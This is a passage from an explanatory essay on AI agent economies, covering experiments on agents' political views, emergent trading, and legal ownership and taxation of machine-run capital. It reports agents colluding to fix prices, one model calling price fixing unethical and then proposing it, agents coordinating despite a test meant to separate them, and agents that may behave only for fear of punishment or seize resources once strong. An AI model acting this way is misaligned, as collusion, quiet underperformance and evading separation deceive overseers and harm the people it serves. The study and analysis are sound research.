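Half of the agents had their work accepted quickly. The others had to revise adequate work five or six times for a manager who told them only that it still didn't fully meet the requirements. Hall, Imas and Nguyen also varied whether the manager was respectful or curt, how the team divided its pay, and whether agents that performed poorly risked being "shut down and replaced". Afterwards, the agents rated their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7.

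Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, by an average of about 2–5% of the scale (roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points). Measured in standard deviations, the effect was largest for Sonnet, at 0.6, which is usually considered medium to large. Sonnet also became more favourable to trade unions and redistribution, but the other two models did not.

Newspaper accounts made the change sound more dramatic. Mint described the agents as communicating like workers "who had just discovered Karl Marx". It also stressed the threats of shutdown, but Hall, Imas and Nguyen found that the pointless repetition caused the change, while the manager's treatment of the agents and the amount they received made no large difference.

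In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. Copies that read notes from overworked agents expressed more radical views even when their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described working conditions. A complaint could therefore spread between agents without anyone intending to pass on an ideology.

These results are all stated opinions. The agents answered questionnaires and wrote short articles, but the study didn't measure whether they worked less, refused tasks or organised. Hall, Imas and Nguyen describe the agents as role-playing in a sense, and saw clear signs that some agents knew they were in a study.

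Other experiments suggest that what agents write may not predict what they will do. Zhang and Shang used a simple text search to find 169 possible promises in their agents' messages, but only 54 met their definition of a real commitment. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run as "market stabilization". An agent might also slow down its work without saying anything about unions.

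Even if AI agents did act on their stated views, that would not show that they reject markets. A union bargains over wages within a market, and redistribution leaves most private ownership in place. The views would matter more for capitalism, because they suggest that hired AI systems might resist an arrangement in which other AI systems owned the hardware and set the terms.

### Learners without human text

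Agents can also learn to trade without having read about it. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and two colleagues at DeepMind (2022) placed agents in a simulated world where they could produce, consume and barter goods. The agents learned by reinforcement, which means trying actions and repeating those that brought rewards.

The agents' behaviour came to resemble a simple market. When the researchers changed supply or demand, production, consumption and exchange rates moved in the directions economics textbooks predict. Goods were also cheaper where they were abundant. Nobody had programmed these prices, and the agents could not have copied them from books or websites.

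But Johanson and colleagues found that changes to the agents' rewards, bartering actions, structure or ability to consume the goods they traded could either help this behaviour emerge or prevent it. The researchers built the environment to find out which features produce elementary economics, so they supplied the means of barter themselves. The experiment is good evidence that exchange isn't merely a human custom, since it shows that simple learners can discover the gains from trade, but not that they would build a market if they had another way to get what they wanted.

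### Joint work by messages

Agents also work together without paying one another. The AI Village, a public project run by the organisation Sage, gives several agents a computer each and a shared group chat. People set them a goal, such as raising money for charity, and the agents divide the work by sending messages. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated through messages during a test that was supposed to keep them apart.

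These cases fit the earlier argument that agents with a common aim have little use for payments. They don't show that agents prefer to coordinate through messages rather than prices, since the people who run the Village chose both the goal and the chat. Coordination among machines is not in itself evidence of a market, even when thousands of agents take part.

### Whether human habits predict machine choices

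An agent that gives energy to a neighbour may have worked out that an active neighbour is worth more to it than an inactive one, or it may be imitating stories from its training data. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, in which loans, campaign promises and complaints about managers are common. Zhang and Shang are right that nobody programmed their agents to lend or campaign, but the agents could have learned both from this writing.

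The experiment provides some evidence against pure imitation. GPT agents almost stopped making transfers once energy no longer affected survival, although their accounts looked the same as before. This suggests they were responding to consequences. The worlds described in neutral words are less informative, because a model can recognise an election whatever it is called.

Human writing also describes monasteries, armies, planned economies, cartels and theft, so a model that imitates people has many examples besides markets to follow. Its situation and instructions may determine which one it follows. An agent told to make money from a vending machine will probably act like a shopkeeper, and one that joins a charity project will act like a volunteer.

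Developers' later training can also change the habits a model learns from text. Opus 5 colluded in all its Arena games, but its successor never did. Andon Labs suspects that models misbehave when their training rewards it. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 seemed to decline unethical actions to avoid bad consequences, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that avoids cartels only because it might be punished could start forming them once nobody could punish it.

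Machines might also keep markets out of habit, a possibility that neither the choice argument nor the selection argument covers. People could train them to seek profit and connect them to existing banks, contracts and exchanges, which the machines might keep using. Property could then persist as the kind of focal point that Assadi describes. Current experiments are a better guide to such inherited habits than to what a machine would choose after considering every alternative.

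They are a worse guide to what powerful machines would do. These agents, like those in the auction economy of Qi and colleagues, could not take over their rivals' accounts, prove to rivals what code they were running, or merge aims with them. By Shulman's reasoning, such agents might trade peacefully only while they are weak, so we can't tell from watching weak agents trade whether they respect property or lack the opportunity to take it.

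Researchers could test whether agents trade out of habit or because it gets better results by making trade the worse option. Suppose six agents need energy, every trade uses up some of it, and a common pool would leave each agent with 20% more than trading does. Agents that chose by results would set up the pool, while agents that kept trading would probably be following human custom. The researchers could then make trade the better option to check that the agents didn't prefer pools regardless of results. They could run the same tests on reinforcement learners that had never seen human text.

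A harder version would let one agent trade peacefully for some time, then give it the power to seize everything without risk. If it took the others' energy, its earlier trading would have been a poor guide to how it would behave once it was strong. If it kept trading, something other than fear would be restraining it, and the researchers would still have to test whether that restraint survived further training.

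## Who would own and govern resources

People wrote the trading rules in these experiments and owned the computers the agents used. In a machine-dominated economy, someone else might own the energy, chips and land and collect the income from them.

### Four outcomes

If many machines keep separate aims and property rights hold, they would form a competitive market. If the costs of coordinating work inside firms fall faster than the costs of dealing with outsiders, a few giant machine firms could own most resources. One planner could end up in control if one system gains a decisive lead or if the machines' goals merge completely. Machines could also own power plants and chip factories in common and trade only what these produce.

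| Outcome | Who sets the rules | Who could lose access | What people could still own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive machine market | Whoever enforces property, such as a court or a coalition of machines | Anyone who can't pay the market price | Whatever they started with and haven't sold, spent or paid in tax |
| A few giant machine firms | The firms, by agreement or threat | Customers and suppliers that the firms refuse to deal with | Land, savings and shares, as long as the firms honour them |
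| One planner | The planner | Anyone the planner chooses | Nothing secure, though the planner may grant allowances |
| Common machine ownership | The members, by vote or by a fixed formula | Everyone who isn't a member | Personal goods, and a share of the common stock if people are members |

In a competitive market, people lose access to resources when prices rise beyond what they can afford. Suppose a household has an income of 40 and spends 10 of it on electricity. If data centres bid the price up fivefold, the same electricity costs 50. The household still owns its home but can't afford to heat and light it as before. A household that also owned part of a solar farm might gain from the same price rise.

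Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe one way giant firms could emerge. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, AI makes it cheaper for a firm to keep unrelated skills together, and the same skills become useful in more industries. The economy can then switch abruptly from many specialists to a few firms that operate almost everywhere. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm needn't have market power, and that market power needn't harm consumers. But a landowner can do little with a site if the only electricity supplier refuses to connect it. A second supplier helps only if the two don't collude.

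Under a single planner, people might live very well if the planner cared about them, but they would have nobody to appeal to if it didn't.

How much common ownership would benefit people depends on who the owners are. A thousand machines could share every power station equally among themselves and exclude eight billion people. If people held half the memberships, they would get half the income unless the machines changed the rules.

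### What each party starts with

Parties can trade only what they already own, so a market largely preserves the advantages they bring to it. Suppose there are 100 chips and 100 units of energy, and machines A and B each spend half of their wealth on chips and half on energy. One chip then trades for one unit of energy, regardless of who owns what at the start.

| A starts with | B starts with | A after trade | B after trade |
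|---|---|---|---|
| 90 chips, 10 energy | 10 chips, 90 energy | 50 chips, 50 energy | 50 chips, 50 energy |
| 90 chips, 50 energy | 10 chips, 50 energy | 70 chips, 70 energy | 30 chips, 30 energy |
| 90 chips, 90 energy | 10 chips, 10 energy | 90 chips, 90 energy | 10 chips, 10 energy |

All three results are efficient. Trade helps a lot when A has most of the chips and B has most of the energy. When A has most of both, the machines have nothing to trade, and B stays poor even in a perfectly free market. B would gain far more from starting with more resources than from better trading rules.

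An early advantage can also grow. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which AI agents generate data as they work, and their firm uses the data to improve every copy. Suppose A owns 60% of all capital and earns 10% a period, while B owns 40% and earns 8% because it has less data to learn from. If both reinvest everything, A owns about 79% after 50 periods. With equal returns, it would still own 60%.

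Most people's main asset is their ability to work. If compute means that work earns only a tiny share of total income, as in Restrepo's model, their position depends on what else they own and whether they still have political power.

### Whether existing owners would keep their share

People own nearly all capital today, directly or through companies and states. If the law keeps protecting their ownership, equally good AI investment advisers could let them keep their share. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses an essay whose best case is a society like Norway, but much richer and more unequal, with AI in place of oil. Someone who puts $10,000 into a fund that grows a thousandfold would have $10 million.

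This protects owners but doesn't help people who start with nothing. The essay also predicts that states will redistribute less. Rich countries have needed educated, mobile workers, who have been able to demand democracy and a share of the wealth. A state that could replace these workers with AI would have less reason to meet their demands.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2025 that even the owners would lose most of their share, without any theft or revolution. He compared them to the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but was a minor force at best within 100 to 200 years.

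Part of the explanation is that capital changed form. Land had been the main productive asset, but factories and railways offered much higher returns. Aristocrats could have sold their fields and invested in the new industries, but they would have had to know which ones to buy. An investor today could buy a little of everything, but would still miss the early growth of many new firms, which happens before outsiders can buy in. If a firm's value rises from 1 to 1,000 in private hands and then to 10,000 on the stock market, its founders gain ten thousandfold, while investors who buy in when it lists gain tenfold.

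To capture most of the gain from their property, owners also need to know what it is worth to others. A landlord could charge a farmer nearly everything a field yielded because its yield was predictable. The landlord couldn't tell how much a factory on that field would earn, so the industrialist kept more of the gain. Someone renting a power plant to an AI system could be similarly unable to tell what it is worth to the system. If the electricity is worth 100 to the system and the owner charges 60, the system keeps 40 to invest.

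Small losses of this kind compound, as in azsantosk's model. If 1% of the original owners' share passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners hold less than half after 69 rounds. Millidge adds that a firm's managers usually have more practical control than its investors, and that this gap would widen if the managers were machines that thought faster and understood the business better.

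Millidge's history supports the claim that old owners lose ground to new ones, but the new owners of factories were also people. Machines could become the next owners only if they could keep what they earned. If every machine's earnings belonged to a person, the value would pass from today's investors to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. Millidge concludes that people should prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs from emerging. He also thinks that many people could become much richer while their share of the economy shrank, and that human political power might outlast economic power.

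Alexander questions whether property would survive in its present form. Superintelligent systems might rule like benevolent gods and even out wealth. He isn't optimistic about this, because companies would have to build systems that act on their own moral judgement, and both companies and governments prefer systems that obey them. He finds it "pretty likely" that governments would keep control and that voters would tax the largest fortunes. If the economy grew by 10% a year, an annual tax that cut a fortune's growth from 10% to 8% would halve the fortune's share of the economy in about 38 years.

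Existing property titles also don't cover most of the resources a growing machine economy could use. Alexander notes that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, and that somebody would have to decide how to divide property in space. The rule for assigning first claims there could matter more than who owns what on Earth.

He suggests asking whether an AI system is instructed to side with its developer or with the government when the two conflict. The answer may show who controls resources better than a shareholder register does, because legal ownership of a power plant gives little control if the AI systems running it obey someone else.

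### What the law allows now

US law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal persons, so they can't own property or make contracts in their own right. When an agent buys chips, it acts for the person or company that uses it.

Some states have tried to permanently bar AI from legal personhood. Legislators in 12 states have introduced bans since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. Idaho acted in 2022, when its legislators were more worried about rights for animals and rivers than about AI. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

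Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars any governmental entity from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, land, weather or plants. The same chapter defines legal personhood to include the rights of persons other than individuals (Utah Legislature, 2024), so the ban covers the kind of personhood that companies have.

Tennessee's bill seems narrower. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that it passed by votes of 26–6 and 93–2 in April 2026 and excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". As described there, it does not directly address artificial persons such as companies, although AI Frontiers reads all four laws as broad bans. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in late June, but AI Frontiers counted it as law by 1 September.

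Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94–2 in March 2026, and Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator also wants to stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. These efforts are in tension with federal policy. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 calling for states to stop regulating AI on their own.

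The bans change little for now because AI systems had no such rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, the bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood. In a machine-dominated economy, a ban would work only if somebody could still enforce it against the machines. A ban also doesn't settle whether a machine could run a company that owns the property.

### Control without title

A company is a legal person whoever manages it, so it can own a data centre and sign contracts while an AI system makes every decision. *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023) points out that several US states don't require people to oversee a limited liability company (LLC). In some states, an LLC can even exist without owners, for instance after all of them have died. Courts usually apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so one permissive state might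 be enough for such a company to operate nationwide.

Doing this deliberately could be harder. Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because the process requires human involvement.

A trust could also separate control from legal ownership. A human or corporate trustee would hold the property for somebody else's benefit, and the trust's terms could require the trustee to follow an AI system's investment decisions.

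Delaware is considering a type of company designed to be managed by AI. Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai, argued for it in Fortune (2026), saying that giving an autonomous system a legal form creates a clear entity to hold responsible and sue for damages.

Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create a new form of company called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage it, and its single member would be a person or an ordinary Delaware company, partnership or trust. The member would own the right to the profits. The law would presume that the agent knew whatever it could derive from its training and intended the foreseeable results of its actions. An AIC's assets would have to exceed its debts by more than a minimum set by the secretary of state, and it would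 have to hold at least that minimum in cash.

Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that the AIC could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its member would generally not be liable for its debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or failure to provide enough capital. The state would test the idea for 30 months, and each AIC would have to keep a log of its agent's actions. On 30 November 2026, the bill was still pending, and the legislature was due to return in January 2027.

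Under this bill, a machine would control assets without being entitled to the profits. But an AIC that reinvested everything could control more and more capital while its owner received nothing. The bill bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, which blocks a simple chain of machine-run companies with no person at the top. If an AIC could own an ordinary LLC, however, such a chain could still form, because that LLC could become the member of a second AIC.

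Critics worry more about who would pay for harm. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* quotes law professor Christopher Bruner, who sees no overall plan for dealing with the consequences. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that House Oversight Committee chair James Comer has warned of possible federal legislation.

According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that owners can create AI entities at almost no cost, so they can spread their business over many companies with little capital. A company with assets of 10,000 could pay in full for harm of 5,000, but if its owner had divided it into 100 companies with 100 each, the victim could recover only 100 from the one that caused the harm. Delaware's draft partly addresses this by requiring enough capital for the business as well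 as the fixed minimum, but officials would have to judge what was enough for thousands of companies. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail together.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose machine-only corporations because they expect almost any rights for AI to lead to more and eventually to disempower people. They want people to keep control of AI systems, which would be registered and make decisions that a court can read. Legislators could grant AI a narrow right and stop there, as they have with companies, which can own property but can't vote. But if AI managers already control most of the capital, people could be disempowered without AI gaining any further rights.

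### Separate markets and equal budgets

Another approach is to let AI agents trade but keep their economy partly separate from the human one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this a sandbox economy in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Agents would use their own currency in their own digital markets, and people would oversee its exchange for ordinary money. The "permeability" of the boundary is how much events in one economy affect the other. In the 2010 flash crash, automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices. A less permeable boundary might stop a similar crash among agents from spreading to the human economy.

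The boundary around an agent economy can't be complete, because a sealed economy would be useless to people. No company or government can decide alone how permeable the boundary is. Each firm could gain by connecting its agents to outside customers, and together these decisions would open the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a vast and permeable agent economy to emerge by default.

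"Virtual Agent Economies" also suggests giving every user the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as compute and data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his "envy test", a division of resources is equal only if no one would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

For example, suppose two users each get 100 credits to spend on 10 hours of compute and access to 10 datasets. The first values an hour three times as much as a dataset, and the second has the opposite preference. At a price of 10 credits per item, the first buys all the compute and the second buys all the data. If each user's less-preferred item is worth 1 point to them, each gets 30 points, compared with 20 from an equal split. Neither would want to swap, so the result passes the test.

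It would still pass if the first user's agent could do twice as much with an hour of compute, because the test compares what people receive, not what their agents achieve with it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may also bid more skilfully, as the Opus agents did in Project Deal, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

Equal budgets can become unequal if unspent credits carry over. An agent that earns 5% a month on its savings would have nearly 19 times as many credits after five years as it started with. If credits expire instead, no agent can build up capital this way, and the economy would allocate resources through markets without the reinvestment that defines capitalist practice.

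A government could run such a system while people still controlled most production and the exchange of currencies. Once machines did most of the production, people would be on the smaller side of the boundary, and closing it would cut them off from energy and chips before it hurt the machines. Machines built to serve their users might keep the budgets anyway. Among machines with their own aims, the poor would favour equal budgets, but the rich would oppose them and have more means to get their way. Copying would also cause the same problem as in an open pool, since each copy could claim a budget.

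### Registration, liability and licences

Courts and tax offices need to know whom they are dealing with. Hadfield and Koh recall that China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and that Athenians had to register as citizens before they could own land or use the courts to enforce contracts. AI agents have no comparable identity system.

One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for what it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control, and an owner who tells an agent to "make $1 million" may not know how it will try to do so.

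The alternative is to let injured parties sue the agent itself. This requires the agent to control assets that a court can freeze and seize. An agent with 1,000 in its account can't pay for damage of 10,000, and the threat of losing 1,000 may not deter it if breaking the law would bring in more. AI Frontiers suggests that judges could cut off a lawbreaking agent's compute, but this works only if the data centre's operator obeys the judge.

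Hadfield and Koh also discuss licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, and records of how agents have behaved. Records let trading partners avoid cheats, but they can do harm if one accident excludes an agent forever. Agents might sell good reputations or falsify their histories. In theoretical work by Pei, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, though it can sometimes survive among players with shorter lives. Since machines might operate for centuries, records that nobody can alter would be especially important to them.

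This gives machines a reason of their own to keep registers. A machine that sells batteries on credit would benefit from knowing whether a buyer has paid others and whether it has defaulted before under another name. Machines would have much less reason to keep the rule that each agent must answer to a person, because they could run the same register with machines as the only accountable parties.

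### Taxing land, compute and capital

In a 2019 paper, the economist Anton Korinek described both people and artificial agents as economic actors that absorb resources and supply services. On this view, the electricity and chips a machine uses are its consumption, so an economy of machines could continue without human customers, as it also does in Ely and Szentes's model. Korinek warned that people could lose out to a growing population of machines in competition for resources.

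In later work with Lee Lockwood, Korinek considered how governments could raise money as this happened. Revenue from taxes on wages would shrink first. Taxes on what people buy could replace it for a time, but these would also fail if machines absorbed most of what the economy produced. Governments would then have to tax the machines, which they compare to harvesting a growing stock, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

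Suppose machines own capital of 100 that grows by 10% a year before tax. An annual tax that cuts growth to 8% raises 2 in the first year, while one that cuts it to 2% raises 8. After about 25 years, the lighter tax brings in more each year, so patient people would choose it. But after 50 years, machines would own about 4,700 under the lighter tax and 270 under the heavier one, and the greater wealth might make them better able to resist taxation. People who expected to lose the power to collect would have a reason to tax heavily early on or to acquire capital themselves.

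A public fund could buy shares in machine firms and pay the dividends to everyone. This would not require a new tax every year. But firms that reinvested all their profits would pay no dividends, so the fund would need enough votes to demand them.

One advantage of a land tax is that owners can't respond by producing less land. If a site earns 100 a year as a data centre, a tax of 60 leaves 40, and the data centre is still its best use. Governments could exempt one home per person to avoid taxing people who earn nothing from their land. Machines might keep a land tax among themselves because it discourages owners from hoarding good sites and could pay for a shared grid, but neither is a reason for them to keep the home exemption.

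Taxing compute can reduce the amount in use or push it elsewhere. If a chip earns 12 an hour and costs 10 to run, its owner would keep it running under an hourly tax of 1 but shut it down under a tax of 3. To enforce a tax, governments could meter large data centres and watch the few factories that make advanced chips. Enforcement would become harder if machines built their own factories, and a region with no tax could outgrow the others.

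All these taxes could become easy to afford. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the economy produces today. But machines would still need a reason to pay. Those built to care about people would have one, and others might support a fund that they could draw on themselves. A machine with a 5% chance of ruin each year has about a 64% chance of being ruined at least once in 20 years, so it might accept a tax that guaranteed every owner a minimum income.

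Copying makes such a guarantee hard to keep. Alexander points out that if every person received a basic income, someone would have to limit how many children people could have, because one parent might create a million. Copying would need an even stricter limit if machines could draw on the fund, but excluding them would mean they paid taxes without getting any insurance in return.
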